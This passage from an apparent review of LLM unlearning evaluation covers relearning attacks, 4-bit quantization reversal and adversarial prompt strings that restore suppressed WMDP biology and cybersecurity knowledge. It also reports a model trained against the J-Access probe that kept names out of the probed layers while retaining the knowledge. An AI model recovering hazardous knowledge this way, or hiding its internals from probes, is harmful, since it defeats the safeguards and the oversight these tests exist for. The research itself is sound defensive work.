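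Knowledge from pretraining can return in the same way. Łucki and co-authors, as quoted by Feng and colleagues, found that very little further training largely reversed RMU's low score on WMDP's biology questions. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) studies how knowledge returns after training on harmless text that doesn't overlap with the target, and attributes this to syntax. If so, a tester who chooses harmless text only by its subject could underestimate how much returns.

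### Can the test supply the answers?

Feng and colleagues object that a relearning test may teach the model the knowledge it is meant to detect. They wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions, ten about each author in TOFU. They trained Phi-1.5, a small model released before TOFU existed, on 100, 200 or 500 of the questions and tested it on others. Its accuracy on the held-out questions improved significantly. If an unlearned model had improved in the same way, a tester might have concluded that it still knew the facts.

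The experiment doesn't show what Phi-1.5 learned. It may have become better at multiple choice, learned a pattern in how the correct options were written, or learned something relevant about the people in the held-out questions. The set has ten questions per author, so the questions can't each concern a different person, as Feng and colleagues assumed when they expected no carry-over. If they drew 500 questions at random, about 94% of the authors would appear in the training questions, and learning where someone was born helps with a question about their nationality.

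A tester doesn't need to know which explanation is right, as long as a retrained model gets the same further training. The retrained model would benefit from the same clues, so the tester can subtract its gain. In the experiment with the 180 remaining authors, that gain was almost zero. The objection is more serious for tests that report only the unlearned model's scores before and after the further training. *BLADE* (2026), for example, reports that its own method does worse after one pass of training on TOFU's forget set. It measures this as a percentage fall in a combined score, which doesn't separate returning knowledge from new learning.

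Feng and colleagues raise the same objection to prompts. Łucki and co-authors had used a computer search to find a string of 100 tokens that raised an unlearned model's accuracy on WMDP's biology questions to about 55%. Feng and colleagues estimate how much information this would take if the model knew nothing, and how much the string could hold:

$$\text{needed}\approx 1300\times\log_2 4\times 0.55\approx 1430\ \text{bits}$$

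$$\text{available}\approx 100\times\log_2 32000\approx 1500\ \text{bits}$$

An answer to a four-option question takes two bits, and each token is one of about 32,000, so the string has more than enough room for the answers. It could hold fewer of them, because a model that guesses gets a quarter of the questions right. Supplying the answers to 40% of the questions and guessing the rest would also give 55%, and would take only 1,040 bits.

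But the calculation only shows how much information the string could have held. The search used fewer than ten questions, whose answers amount to at most 20 bits. Any information in the string about the other answers, nearly 1,300 of them, had to come from a model used in the search. If it came from the unlearned model, unlearning had not removed it. Some could have come from the original model, because the search also pulled the unlearned model's activations towards the original's, but it did so only on those few questions.

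To support their argument, Feng and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B on the answers to the biology test until it overfitted, then used this model and seven questions to find a string. With the string in front of each question, the original model's accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. The researchers conclude that a prompt can inject knowledge. However, a search with seven questions produced about 180 extra correct answers, so a simpler explanation is that the string helped a small model use what it had already learned. Repeating the experiment with a model trained to memorise wrong answers could distinguish the two explanations. If the resulting string led the original model to choose those same wrong answers, the string must have carried them.

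### Relearning on unrelated facts

The safest relearning test supplies only facts that can't help with the tested ones. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, built a test around this idea. They start from a strict definition of removal. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If unlearning has removed this fact, the weights should not be predictably different from what they would have been had the answer been 1949. In symbols, the mutual information between the unlearned weights U(θ) and the answer Y is zero:

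$$I(U(\theta);Y)=0$$

Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Nobody can compute it for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it indirectly. They make a model unlearn a collection of independent facts, then give the tester four fifths of them, 628 questions, for further training. The tester is scored on the other 157. Unlearning suppressed both groups in the same way, so practice on one group may restore access to the other, but it can't teach facts that are independent of it. Their score compares the unlearned model with the original after both have had this training:

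$$\text{recovery rate}=\frac{\text{unlearned model's accuracy on held-back facts}}{\text{original model's accuracy on held-back facts}}$$

The experiments used RMU, gradient difference and training on random wrong answers, mostly with Llama 3 8B. The test material included the years of twentieth-century events, exam questions, and a version of WMDP with fewer questions that give away each other's answers. For knowledge from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% among models that had lost no more than 5% of their accuracy on retained knowledge.

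Guessing inflates that figure somewhat. Suppose the original model gets 80% on four-option questions. An unlearned model with no knowledge left would still get 25% by guessing, for a recovery rate of 31%. A recovery rate of 88% would mean an accuracy of about 70%. That is 45 of the original model's 55 points above chance, so the recovery rate corrected for guessing would still be 82%.

It is harder to establish that the facts are independent. Knowing the year of one event reveals little about the year of another, but nobody has a control model trained on everything except these dates. Deeb and Roger therefore also used random names with random birth years, which are practically guaranteed to be independent. A model has to learn such facts by fine-tuning, however, and their results suggest that unlearning looks more robust on fine-tuned facts than on pretrained ones. The facts that provide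 the strongest control are therefore also the least realistic. The same concern applies to TOFU and MUSE, which also add their material by fine-tuning.

Deeb and Roger also criticise tests that only count how many training steps recovery takes. Without a baseline, nobody can say whether 50 steps is fast, and a method that makes further training harder can pass without removing any knowledge. Their own test uses multiple choice, and Feng and colleagues found much more recovery with that format than with text scoring, particularly for NPO. A model could therefore pick the right options again and still be unable to state the facts. But the other facts used for retraining don't contain the information needed to pick those options, so it must have remained in the model.

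### Compressing the weights

Quantization adds no facts, so it can't reteach the model what it unlearned. People also routinely quantize models to run them on cheaper hardware, so they could undo unlearning without meaning to.

*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024, a different team from the one that introduced NPO) was the first paper to test this extensively. It tested gradient ascent and NPO on MUSE, each alone and with two kinds of retain loss. With a retain loss, the unlearned models kept on average 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget, and this rose to 83% after compression to 4 bits per weight. In the worst example the paper highlights, a gradient ascent model went from 13% to 89% on the *Harry Potter* books.

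Rounding explains the effect. Quantization replaces each weight w with the nearest multiple of a step size Δ, which depends on the largest weight in the block and the number of bits N:

$$Q(w)=\Delta\cdot\mathrm{Round}\left(\frac{w}{\Delta}\right),\qquad \Delta=\frac{\max|w|}{2^{N-1}}$$

Suppose the largest weight is 0.8 and unlearning moves another weight from 0.33 to 0.31. Quantizing to 4 bits rounds weights in steps of 0.1, so both values become 0.3 and the change disappears. With 8 bits, the step is only 0.00625, so the values become about 0.331 and 0.313 and most of the change survives. Unlearning typically makes small changes because researchers use low learning rates to protect utility. The peak learning rate in MUSE's experiments was a thirtieth of the one used to train Llama 3 8B.

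In later results, the failure is common but not universal. *QUAIL* (2026) found that most of its baseline methods lost much of their forgetting after 4-bit quantization, and that over 99.9% of the weights rounded to the same values as before unlearning. *KUDA* (2026) followed the 2024 protocol on MUSE and WMDP and found no consistent recovery for its own method at 4 or 8 bits, although 4-bit compression reduced utility somewhat. Dorna and colleagues saw no distinctive rise in ROUGE on TOFU after quantizing their unlearned models.

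Compression can also affect the same method differently on different texts. In *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), it raised the new method's content score on MUSE's news articles by 9.4 points, to 28.8, but lowered the score on the books by 5.4 points. The higher news score is still below the 33.3 that Fan and colleagues reported for a retrained model, which is the ideal for deletion. Compression seems to have reversed some of the unlearning on the news articles, but this moved the score closer to the ideal because the method had lowered it too far.

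A model that passes a quantization test can still fail a relearning test. *RepSelect* (2026) compared several tests on models that had unlearned WMDP's biology material. For every unlearning method, fine-tuning on the relearning data was at least as strong as any other test. Compression and training on harmless data recovered at most 0.1 points on models unlearned with the paper's own method. Quantization is therefore most useful as a first check, because it needs no data or training, and a model that regains the forgotten material has clearly failed.

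### How the settings decide the result

A relearning test has many settings, and testers rarely vary them. Chen and colleagues varied them on TOFU, again with the 20 forgotten authors. They first changed the learning rate, training for one pass over the questions about all 200 authors.

| Learning rate | Retrained | RMU | NPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.060 | 0.035 | 0.085 |
| Half the usual rate | 0.062 | 0.047 | 0.104 |
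| Usual rate | 0.068 | 0.461 | 0.137 |
| Twice the usual rate | 0.103 | 0.611 | 0.259 |
| Five times | 0.135 | 0.358 | 0.270 |
| Ten times | 0.109 | 0.134 | 0.134 |

RMU looks more robust than NPO when training after unlearning uses half the usual learning rate, but far less robust at the usual rate. At ten times the usual rate, the two are equal because the training has damaged every model, including the retrained one.

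The optimizer, the rule that turns errors into weight changes, mattered just as much. Training with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) recovered nothing from any model, with or without momentum, while Adagrad raised RMU to 0.597 and NPO to 0.208. All of these runs used ten times the usual learning rate, but SGD often needs a much higher rate than other optimizers, so a better-tuned SGD run might have recovered something. A report that an unlearned model "resisted relearning" could therefore mean only that the tester chose an ineffective optimizer.

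The team then varied the data, going back to the usual optimizer and learning rate.

| Data for one pass of further training | Retrained | RMU | NPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remaining authors only | 0.059 | 0.039 | 0.097 |
| Forgotten authors only | 0.066 | 0.038 | 0.093 |
| Forgotten authors, reworded | 0.065 | 0.037 | 0.084 |
| Equal mix of forgotten and remaining | 0.067 | 0.087 | 0.111 |
| All authors | 0.068 | 0.461 | 0.137 |

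Chen and colleagues conclude that access to the forgotten examples makes a test strong. The first and last rows support this. Adding 400 questions about forgotten authors to 3,600 about the others raised RMU's score from 0.039 to 0.461. But training on those 400 questions alone had no effect, probably because one pass over them is only a tenth as much training. The amount of training and the access to forgotten examples both seem to matter, and the experiment doesn't separate them. Access isn't always necessary either, since the collapsed gradient ascent model recovered after training only on questions about the remaining authors.

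Even with every setting fixed, the result depends on which copy of a model the tester uses. After further training, the NPO model in these tables went from 0.085 to 0.137 in the usual test. Another NPO model in the same paper, with lower utility, went from 0.096 to 0.396 after the same training. Both had been trained to forget the same authors.

Chen and colleagues excluded any test that didn't raise at least one method's score by 0.10 or more, because such a test can't show which methods are more robust. This rule is sensible for comparing methods, but it would discard every test if every method had truly removed the knowledge. A better safeguard is to include a model known to retain hidden knowledge, such as the RMU model here. A test is informative if it raises that model's score and leaves the retrained model's score almost unchanged.

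### One budget for every model

Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, applied a single modest training budget to every model. They did not try stronger settings, and they claim only to rank the models at that budget, not to measure how robust any of them is. These are some of their results for Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over WMDP's biology and cybersecurity questions. The original model scored 57.0%.

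| Method | After unlearning | After further training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obliviate | 56.6% | 57.2% | 0.6 |
| DPO | 51.7% | 57.6% | 5.9 |
| NPO | 40.3% | 56.2% | 15.9 |
| Adaptive-RMU | 26.3% | 56.5% | 30.2 |
| GradDiff | 25.7% | 25.8% | 0.1 |

Further training barely raised the Obliviate model's accuracy because the model had forgotten almost nothing. This result is useful as a rough control because the model still got 43% of the questions wrong and further training barely helped with those, so the training data probably taught few new answers. The GradDiff model gained nothing because unlearning had damaged it so badly that its general accuracy was also at chance.

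The three methods in between all returned to within one point of the original model. Their gains differ only because unlearning had lowered their scores by different amounts, so DPO's small gain doesn't make it more robust than Adaptive-RMU. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) warns about this problem and compares models that start from nearly the same accuracy on the forget questions.

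With NPO on another model, Qwen3-32B, the gain was only 0.1 points. But the model still answered 83% of the biology questions correctly after unlearning, so the small gain isn't evidence of excellent resistance. Collapse doesn't guarantee a small gain either. Gradient ascent had reduced Zephyr-7B's accuracy to chance on nearly everything, yet the model regained 16.5 points on the forget questions.

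Using the same fixed budget for every model keeps the test's compute low and the conditions equal, but it doesn't guarantee that the ranking will hold in other settings. RMU and NPO swapped ranks on TOFU when only the learning rate changed, and the same could happen in this test.

### Forecasting recovery

Relearning tests are slow and their results depend heavily on the settings, so several teams have looked for signs inside a model that predict how it will respond to relearning. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) argues that evaluations should in any case check whether a model's internal representations have changed as they would have under retraining.

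Chen and colleagues use only the weights and a small sample of text. For each weight they estimate how much it matters on text about the forgotten material compared with retained text (F), and the reverse (R). They then compare both patterns with the squared weight changes that unlearning made (D):

$$\text{FRAG}=\cos(F,D)-\cos(R,D)$$

The cosine score is high when two patterns match. The reasoning is that further training on retained text hardly affects weights that are inactive on such text, so changes to those weights should last. Across 30 TOFU models, higher scores went with less recovery. The rank correlation was −0.78, compared with −0.36 for the total distance the weights had moved. Calculating the score took 25 seconds for the smaller model, while a short relearning test took about 30 minutes. However, GradDiff, NPO and RMU all scored below 0.01, while methods that delete selected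 weights averaged 0.39 or more. The team acknowledges that the score is therefore better at separating these two families than at choosing among ordinary methods.

Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Measure, Don't Optimize*, look at activations instead. They ask a model about a forgotten author without naming the author. If the model doesn't give the name, they check whether part of it is among the ten words most strongly suggested by the middle and later layers. They use a technique called the Jacobian lens, which estimates how the rest of the network would turn those activations into words. If A is the share of questions where the name shows up internally, their score is:

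$$\text{J-Access}=\frac{A_{\text{unlearned}}-A_{\text{retrained}}}{A_{\text{original}}-A_{\text{retrained}}}$$

A score of 0 means a model matches the retrained model, and 1 means it matches the original. The team scored 398 of the unlearned TOFU models that Dorna and colleagues had released. The median score was 0.69, and 85% of the models showed more internal access than the retrained one.

They then ran relearning tests on a selection of these models. They applied both safeguards against teaching, by training on some of the forgotten authors and testing on others, and by putting the retrained model through the same procedure. Models with higher J-Access recovered in fewer steps (a rank correlation of −0.70) and recovered somewhat more (+0.35). The correlation with the amount recovered fell to +0.18 among models that already had acceptable forget quality. A developer would want a forecast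 mainly for those models, since the others have visibly failed.

The score was little or no better than chance at predicting which facts would return. When it was used to pick between a fact that came back and one that didn't, it was right 50% to 56% of the time, depending on the version. The probability of the answer before the test did slightly better, at 58%. Song and colleagues suggest that unlearning blocks a route shared by many facts, and that a little training reopens it for all of them. This would also explain why training on some facts restores others in Deeb and Roger's test.

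J-Access predicts recovery, but training models to lower it did not reduce recovery. Song and colleagues added a penalty on J-Access to the unlearning loss, with three random seeds for each strength. The strongest penalty lowered J-Access from 0.67 to 0.55, but the share of facts that came back after relearning rose from 28% to 39%. The Unlearning Depth Score, the separate measure based on copying activations into the original model, hardly changed. The models had apparently learned to keep the names out of the layers that the penalty covered, without losing the knowledge. A developer can therefore use J-Access to decide which models to test first, but only if the training didn't aim to lower it.

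## Gains reported by methods built for stronger tests

Many newer unlearning methods are built to pass the relearning tests that RMU and NPO fail. Their inventors usually report large improvements, but they also choose the attack, the baseline and the settings. Other teams' results with the same methods are therefore especially useful.

### What other teams found

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa et al., 2024) describes a training procedure that simulates attempts to fine-tune a model's safeguards away, so that the model learns to withstand them. Tamirisa et al. concluded that it was the first method to hold up under the attacks they considered. Qi et al. (2024) and Che et al. (2025) later re-tested it. According to *Deep Ignorance*, both teams found that it struggled to resist fine-tuning, and that the model wrote less fluently and lost unrelated abilities. The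 resistance originally reported didn't carry over to attacks that other teams set up.

Che and co-authors found circuit breaking the most resistant method in their comparison, but *Deep Ignorance* reports that fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid it.

Two other methods, SAM and RepNoise, also did poorly when another team tested them. SAM (sharpness-aware minimization) looks for weights where small changes don't reverse the forgetting. RepNoise adds noise to the model's internal activations on the forget set. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) tested both on small language models and found that they lost much of their effect as relearning got stronger.

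*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* reports more mixed results for SAM and clearly good ones for CIR (collapse of irrelevant representations), which Sondej and Yang introduced in 2025. CIR removes widely shared patterns from each weight update, so that unlearning acts more on what is specific to the facts being unlearned. The experiments used Deeb and Roger's test, which retrains the model on most of the unlearned facts and scores it on the rest. The table shows the percentage scores for Llama-3.1-8B. The base method, MLP Breaking, pushes the outputs of the model's feed-forward blocks away from their original direction. MCU is the paper's own method.

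| Method | Cybersecurity | Biology | Dates of events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no unlearning | 57.6 | 64.0 | 68.4 |
| MLP Breaking | 55.8 | 58.8 | 51.5 |
| with SAM | 47.4 | 48.5 | 47.4 |
| with MCU | 52.0 | 57.5 | 49.5 |
| with CIR | 37.2 | 29.7 | 39.4 |
| with CIR and SAM | 28.5 | 31.4 | 36.9 |
| with CIR and MCU | 31.6 | 26.4 | 30.9 |

CIR lowered the score on all three sets of facts, both alone and when the team combined it with RMU, and it preserved more general knowledge in all six cases. The team, which did not invent CIR, therefore confirmed a gain. The check isn't fully independent, because the team took the hazardous question sets, the accuracy formula and the stopping rule from CIR's inventors.

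SAM helped MLP Breaking, but when the team combined it with gradient ascent, NPO or RMU, it lowered the score by at most 6.6 points and raised it in three of nine cases. One of the SAM results is also probably a copying error, because the full row for dates, including general knowledge and accuracy before relearning, is identical to the row for cybersecurity.

### Changing the minor components

MCU (minor component unlearning) starts from an observation about activations. A few directions account for most of the variation in a model's activations on the forget set, and many minor directions account for the rest. The team found that unlearning mostly changes activations along the dominant directions, and that relearning often reverses more than 90% of the change there. It reverses much less along the minor ones. A simplified analysis gives the share recovered along direction k after T steps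 of relearning:

$$\text{recovered}_k\approx 1-e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T}$$

Here $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along that direction and $c$ is a constant. When relearning has reversed 95% of the change along one direction, it has reversed only about 3% of the change along a direction with a hundredth of the variance.

MCU therefore removes the dominant part of an activation h before computing the forget loss:

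$$P(h)=h-\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\langle h,v_k\rangle v_k$$

The vector $v_0$ points along the average activation, and the others are the directions with the most variance. The loss then acts mainly on the minor directions.

Without CIR, MCU lowered MLP Breaking's scores by only 1.3 to 3.8 points, a smaller drop than expected if dominant directions were the main reason for fast relearning. One possible reason is that MCU restricts the loss but not the weight updates, which can still change the dominant directions. When the team added MCU to CIR, with either base method, the scores fell by a further 3.3 to 8.5 points.

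A control experiment supports the choice of directions. When the team removed 32 random directions instead of the dominant ones, the cybersecurity score after relearning was 37.6%, about the same as with CIR alone. Adding MCU to CIR reduced general knowledge only slightly, with MMLU scores between 63.8% and 64.7%, compared with 65.1% for the original model.

The team also tried an attack that trains the unlearned model to reproduce the original model's activations. After this attack, the cybersecurity score was 28.7% with CIR and MCU, and 35.8% with CIR alone. The attack requires a copy of the original model, which an attacker could simply use instead, so the result is better evidence about the mechanism than about a realistic threat.

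### Matching the amount of forgetting

The size of MCU's advantage depends on how one compares the models. In the main cybersecurity results, relearning raised the CIR model's score from 20.2% to 37.2%, a gain of 17.0 points. With MCU added, the score rose from 25.9% to 31.6%, a gain of 5.7 points. MCU seems to have prevented two thirds of the recovery, but about half of the difference in gains comes from the MCU model's higher starting score, which means it had forgotten less before relearning.

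Comparing only the final scores can mislead in the opposite direction. On the dates, a Qwen3-8B model with CIR went from 39.4% to 40.6% during relearning, and one with CIR and MCU went from 30.1% to 30.9%. Nearly all of the final difference between them was there before relearning began.

To separate the two effects, the team saved a copy of the model after every pass of unlearning and put each copy through the relearning test. They then compared copies with almost the same accuracy before relearning:

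| Facts | Method | Unlearning steps | Before relearning | After relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | CIR | 96 | 23.6% | 38.9% |
| Cybersecurity | CIR and MCU | 208 | 23.9% | 32.6% |
| Biology | CIR | 154 | 23.2% | 29.6% |
| Biology | CIR and MCU | 231 | 22.8% | 25.4% |

MCU still helps, but on cybersecurity it now prevents about 43% of the recovery instead of two thirds. The matched models also predicted ordinary text about equally well. However, MCU needed more than twice as many unlearning steps on cybersecurity, so the comparison can't rule out that slower unlearning is itself harder to reverse.

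The test sets are also small, with a fifth of the questions in each, or about 41 for cybersecurity and 29 for biology. The table doesn't report variation between runs. The team chose K, the number of directions to remove, partly by how low accuracy stayed after relearning. On biology, accuracy after relearning was 36.7% with a K of 2, worse than the 29.7% for CIR alone, and 24.2% to 26.4% with values from 4 to 32. The gain seems real in these experiments, but the evidence comes from the team that proposed MCU.

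Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, also compared models at the same level of forgetting. They argue that unlearning often leaves the neurons that support an answer in place and makes others suppress it. Their method, SSIUU, adds a penalty to GradDiff when neurons become more suppressive. Before relearning, all the unlearned Llama-3.2-3B models scored 0% on questions about celebrities. After training on a tenth of the forgotten facts, the GradDiff model answered 48.1% of the remaining questions correctly, the NPO model 18.3% and the SSIUU model 14.8%. SSIUU also kept more of the retained knowledge than GradDiff or NPO.

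Two models that both score 0% accuracy may not be closely matched, because accuracy can't fall any further. The right answer may be just below the top choice in one model and extremely improbable in the other. The MCU comparison partly avoids this problem by scoring the probability of the right answer.

### The contrastive method

Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning*, report a gain that varied very little between runs. Their addition, CLReg, separates the model's representations of forgotten and retained material. For each forget question it takes a reworded version and a retained example, and minimises:

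$$L=-2\tau\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\frac{s(z_f,z_f^+)-s(z_f,z_r)}{\tau}\right)\right]$$

Here $z_f$, $z_f^+$ and $z_r$ are the representations of the question, its rewording and the retained example, s is the cosine similarity between two representations, and τ is a setting. The loss falls as the two versions of the question move closer together and further from the retained example.

On TOFU with Llama-3.2-3B, SimNPO's overall score was 0.688, 0.692 and 0.691 with three random seeds. With CLReg, the scores were 0.785, 0.795 and 0.791, an average gain of 0.100 with a standard deviation of 0.003. All six runs began from the same public model, so the standard deviation doesn't measure how the gain varies between original models.

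Other changes mattered more than the seed. SimNPO scored 0.713 in the paper's main results, where CLReg's gain was 0.073, and 0.724 in a separate experiment with the same size of model, where the gain was 0.083. When Tang and Khanna gave SimNPO 15 training passes instead of 10, its score rose from 0.688 to 0.734, which cut CLReg's lead with that seed from 0.097 to 0.051. The 15-pass comparison is arguably fairer, because CLReg made each run take about 41% longer.

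The score also gives full marks for any amount of over-unlearning. For each forgetting measure m, it calculates:

$$\text{progress}=\min\left(\frac{|m_{\text{unlearned}}-m_{\text{original}}|}{|m_{\text{retrained}}-m_{\text{original}}|},\,1\right)$$

A model that far overshoots the retrained model gets the same score of 1 as a model that matches it. On MUSE's news articles, CLReg moved SimNPO's privacy leakage from −90.6, which indicates far too little forgetting, to +88.7, which indicates almost as large an error toward too much forgetting. The overall score still rose from 0.461 to 0.572.

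Some of the gain on TOFU also came with less coherent answers. For questions about forgotten authors, a classifier's average confidence that the answers were normal text fell from 0.868 to 0.585. At 0.3 times its usual strength, CLReg left the answers slightly more coherent than SimNPO's and still raised the score to 0.766. That setting looks like a better choice, though its lead over SimNPO with 15 passes is only 0.032.

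Another experiment suggests that separating the representations with CLReg first makes later unlearning easier. The researchers trained on only the retain loss and CLReg for five passes, then ran ordinary SimNPO for ten. The resulting model scored 0.771, compared with 0.734 after 15 passes of SimNPO alone.

The evidence on relearning is more modest. The attack trained each model on 40 of the 400 forget questions for up to 64 steps. CLReg reduced a measure of average recovery from about 0.33 to 0.23 for SimNPO and from 0.38 to 0.13 for GradDiff, but slightly increased it for NPO. The measure gives the first eight steps more weight than all later steps combined, so it mainly reflects how quickly recovery begins. By 64 steps, the recovery curves with and without CLReg had converged, and Tang and Khanna acknowledge that CLReg slows relearning but does not prevent it.

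CLReg may be more useful for a developer who receives one deletion request after another. After four requests on MUSE's news articles, SimNPO's score on retained knowledge had fallen by 37.1%, compared with 3.0% for the version with CLReg. But the CLReg version forgot less with each request while SimNPO forgot more, so their overall scores ended close, at 0.489 and 0.460. All these gains come from Tang and Khanna's own experiments.

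### Distilling the unlearned model

MCU and CLReg both start from the original model's weights and adjust them. Lee and colleagues tested whether starting from those weights is the underlying problem. They took a model that knew English and Korean and trained it to copy the outputs of a model that had learned only English. The copy became almost indistinguishable from the English-only model on text in both languages. Yet when the team trained both models on Korean, the copy learned it much faster. A third model, trained from random weights to copy the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. An experiment with arithmetic, where the models had to forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction, showed the same pattern.

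The result shows a limit of every metric that compares outputs, including FADE. Even if the unlearned model's outputs perfectly matched the retrained model's, that wouldn't show that the knowledge had been removed from the weights.

It also suggests a remedy, distillation, in which a new "student" model learns to reproduce a "teacher" model's outputs. If the teacher is an unlearned model that no longer shows the forbidden knowledge, a student that starts from random weights has little chance to learn it. Lee and colleagues tried this with GradDiff, RMU and a method that makes the model's predictions on forget data as uncertain as possible. The students resisted relearning much better than their teachers, and some came close to a model trained without the forbidden data. RMU's student did less well on arithmetic, perhaps because its teacher still answered 6.8% of the forbidden problems correctly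 and had lost much of its skill at the other problems.

Training a student from scratch is expensive, so the team also tried resetting the unlearned model only partly:

$$\theta_{\text{student}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}}+\alpha\beta N$$

N is a set of random weights, and β sets the amount of noise. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, each of the student's starting weights is 40% of the old weight plus a little noise. Distillation then repairs the damage. A higher α made the student more resistant to relearning but required more training. At the strongest setting, this procedure, UNDO, matched a model trained on perfectly filtered data while using 60% to 80% of the compute. It needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

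Those results come from small models that the team trained for the experiments. On WMDP, the team used an existing model, Gemma-2-2B, with α = 0.25 and seven relearning attacks. UNDO again slowed recovery, but MMLU scores fell by an average of 4.88%, and other methods offered a similar balance between robustness and utility. Lee and colleagues suspect that they trained the student too little, since distillation used only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining. Their explanation is plausible but untested. The evidence for a large advantage over other methods therefore comes from one team's small models, and the advantage mostly disappeared in that team's most realistic experiment.

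Distillation is better suited to removing a capability than to deleting someone's data. If stolen mathematics solutions had improved the teacher's reasoning on other problems, the student would learn that improvement from the teacher's answers.

### Filtering the data before training

Developers can keep knowledge out of the training data instead of removing it later. *Deep Ignorance* trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without text about dangerous biology. Its stronger filter dropped every document with at least two terms from a blocklist, about 8% of the pretraining documents. A more selective version passed some of these documents to a classifier, which kept the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the training compute, and the paper reports no loss on tests of unrelated abilities.

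The attack ran for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of biology text, much longer than most relearning tests. The filtered models resisted it for more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text, which undid circuit breaking, didn't raise the filtered models' hazardous biology scores. They failed one combined attack, in which the tester fine-tuned the model and also supplied a passage containing the answer, as did every other defence.

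An attack of this length took about 17 hours on two GPUs, so computing time wouldn't stop a determined attacker. Good training text may be harder to get, since WMDP's data and questions cost over $200,000 to make. The filter may work less well than the experiment suggests, because the team drew its blocklist from the same collection of papers that it later used for the attack. A real attacker might train on relevant text that the blocklist missed.

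Results from two teams working on different problems support the general finding. Lee and colleagues found that small models trained without Korean or without multiplication were slow to learn them, and *Deep Ignorance* found the same for biology in much larger models. The finding may hold only for specific knowledge and skills. *Deep Ignorance* also tested models that others had trained on data filtered to remove toxic text, and these did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than models trained on unfiltered data.

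WMDP has no retrained model for relearning tests on knowledge from pretraining. Filtered models can serve as one, which makes them a useful upper reference for unlearning.

Filtering doesn't help with a deletion request that arrives after training, because the developer would have to remove the documents and repeat pretraining for each request. The filter in *Deep Ignorance* also selects text by subject, whereas a deletion request names particular documents. If a novelist asked a company to delete a book, a subject filter might remove thousands of reviews by other people and still miss a chapter that contained none of the filter's listed terms.

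## What a report of an unlearning result should contain

Readers often can't compare two unlearning papers because one of them leaves out how the team tuned its methods, how it worded the questions or what it allowed an attacker to do. Several teams have proposed lists of what to report. The lists overlap a good deal, but some of the most useful controls appear on none of them.

### What researchers recommend

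Thaker and colleagues want suites to specify exactly which data the model should lose. They favour research on data added by fine-tuning, because retraining a model is practical there. They recommend several question formats, including some that developers don't see in advance. This is needed because they found papers that claimed success on PKU-SafeRLHF after testing on the same questions used for training, although the suite supplies separate test questions. They also request membership inference tests and a statement of the attacker assumptions, which most papers omit.

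Feng and colleagues make three recommendations:

- A paper should disclose how much information its attack could have added to the model, and every attack should have a fixed budget for this.
- A table should show how much forgotten material the model reveals in each answer format.
- Tests for memorised text should serve as a high bar. If the model passes the test for having memorised a passage, unlearning has failed, but if it doesn't, the information may still be there.

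The two teams disagree about how widely to test. Feng and colleagues hold that a model hasn't unlearned information if it still reveals it in another format. Thaker and colleagues object to running a "kitchen sink" of attacks on every method, including attacks it was never meant to withstand. Both positions are reasonable, because the relevance of an attack depends on the claim. If a company offers a chatbot that hides its token probabilities, a test that reads those probabilities is weak evidence of what users can get out of it. The same test matters if the company claims to have deleted the knowledge, because it can show that the knowledge is still in the weights.

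Yoon and colleagues ask authors to tie the word "unlearning" to an explicit guarantee and a reference model. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, add that a team should set its thresholds before judging success, and that a claim is unsupported if the team didn't run the test for it. Their survey also covers copies of the data outside the model. A chatbot whose model has unlearned a patient's record can still recite it if the record remains in a document store that the chatbot searches.

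### Attacker assumptions

Thaker and colleagues suggest describing an attacker in four respects, and say that their list is only a starting point.

| Aspect | What a report should state |
|---|---|
| Questions | Whether people ask ordinary questions, look for the most revealing ordinary question, or may enter any string of characters |
| Weights | Whether the attacker can download the model, and whether they can train it further |
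| Interface | Whether the service returns only text or also token probabilities, whether it limits the number of queries, and whether repeated questions get different replies |
| Time | Whether the attacker also has versions of the model from before unlearning |

Some assumptions are more realistic than others. A company can keep its weights private, but it has little control over what its users type.

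A relearning test needs more detail. Tang and Khanna give a good example. For their attack on models trained with and without CLReg, they state the batch size (four), the optimizer (AdamW), the learning rate (10⁻⁵) and the eight points at which they tested each model. They measured recovery as:

$$y_t=\frac{p_t-p_0}{p_{\text{orig}}-p_0}$$

Here $p_t$ is the probability of the forgotten answers after the t-th test, $p_0$ is their probability just after unlearning, and $p_{\text{orig}}$ is their probability in the original model. A value of 1 means full recovery. The formula doesn't include the retrained model, so it can't separate recovered knowledge from new learning.

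The report should also state the format of the attacker's data. Feng and colleagues found that relearning tended to need fewer examples when they had the same format as the data used for unlearning. A tester who uses a different format could mistake the need for more examples for resistance to relearning. A successful attack is more convincing when it uses few examples. For example, Łucki and co-authors restored most of RMU's score by training on just five retained examples.

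### A required core

The table below combines these recommendations with practices from other papers. For example, *LLJ Cards* (2026), which is not specifically about unlearning, proposes questions for documenting evaluations that use a language model as the judge. None of these papers recommends the items marked "Synthesis" in this form, but earlier failures justify them.

| Item | What to report | Failure it prevents | Origin |
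|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Deletion or suppression, and the exact target | A refusal passes for deletion | Thaker and colleagues; Yoon and colleagues |
| Reference | The retrained model and its training history, another target, or "none" | Over-unlearning earns extra credit | Yoon and colleagues; training history is synthesis |
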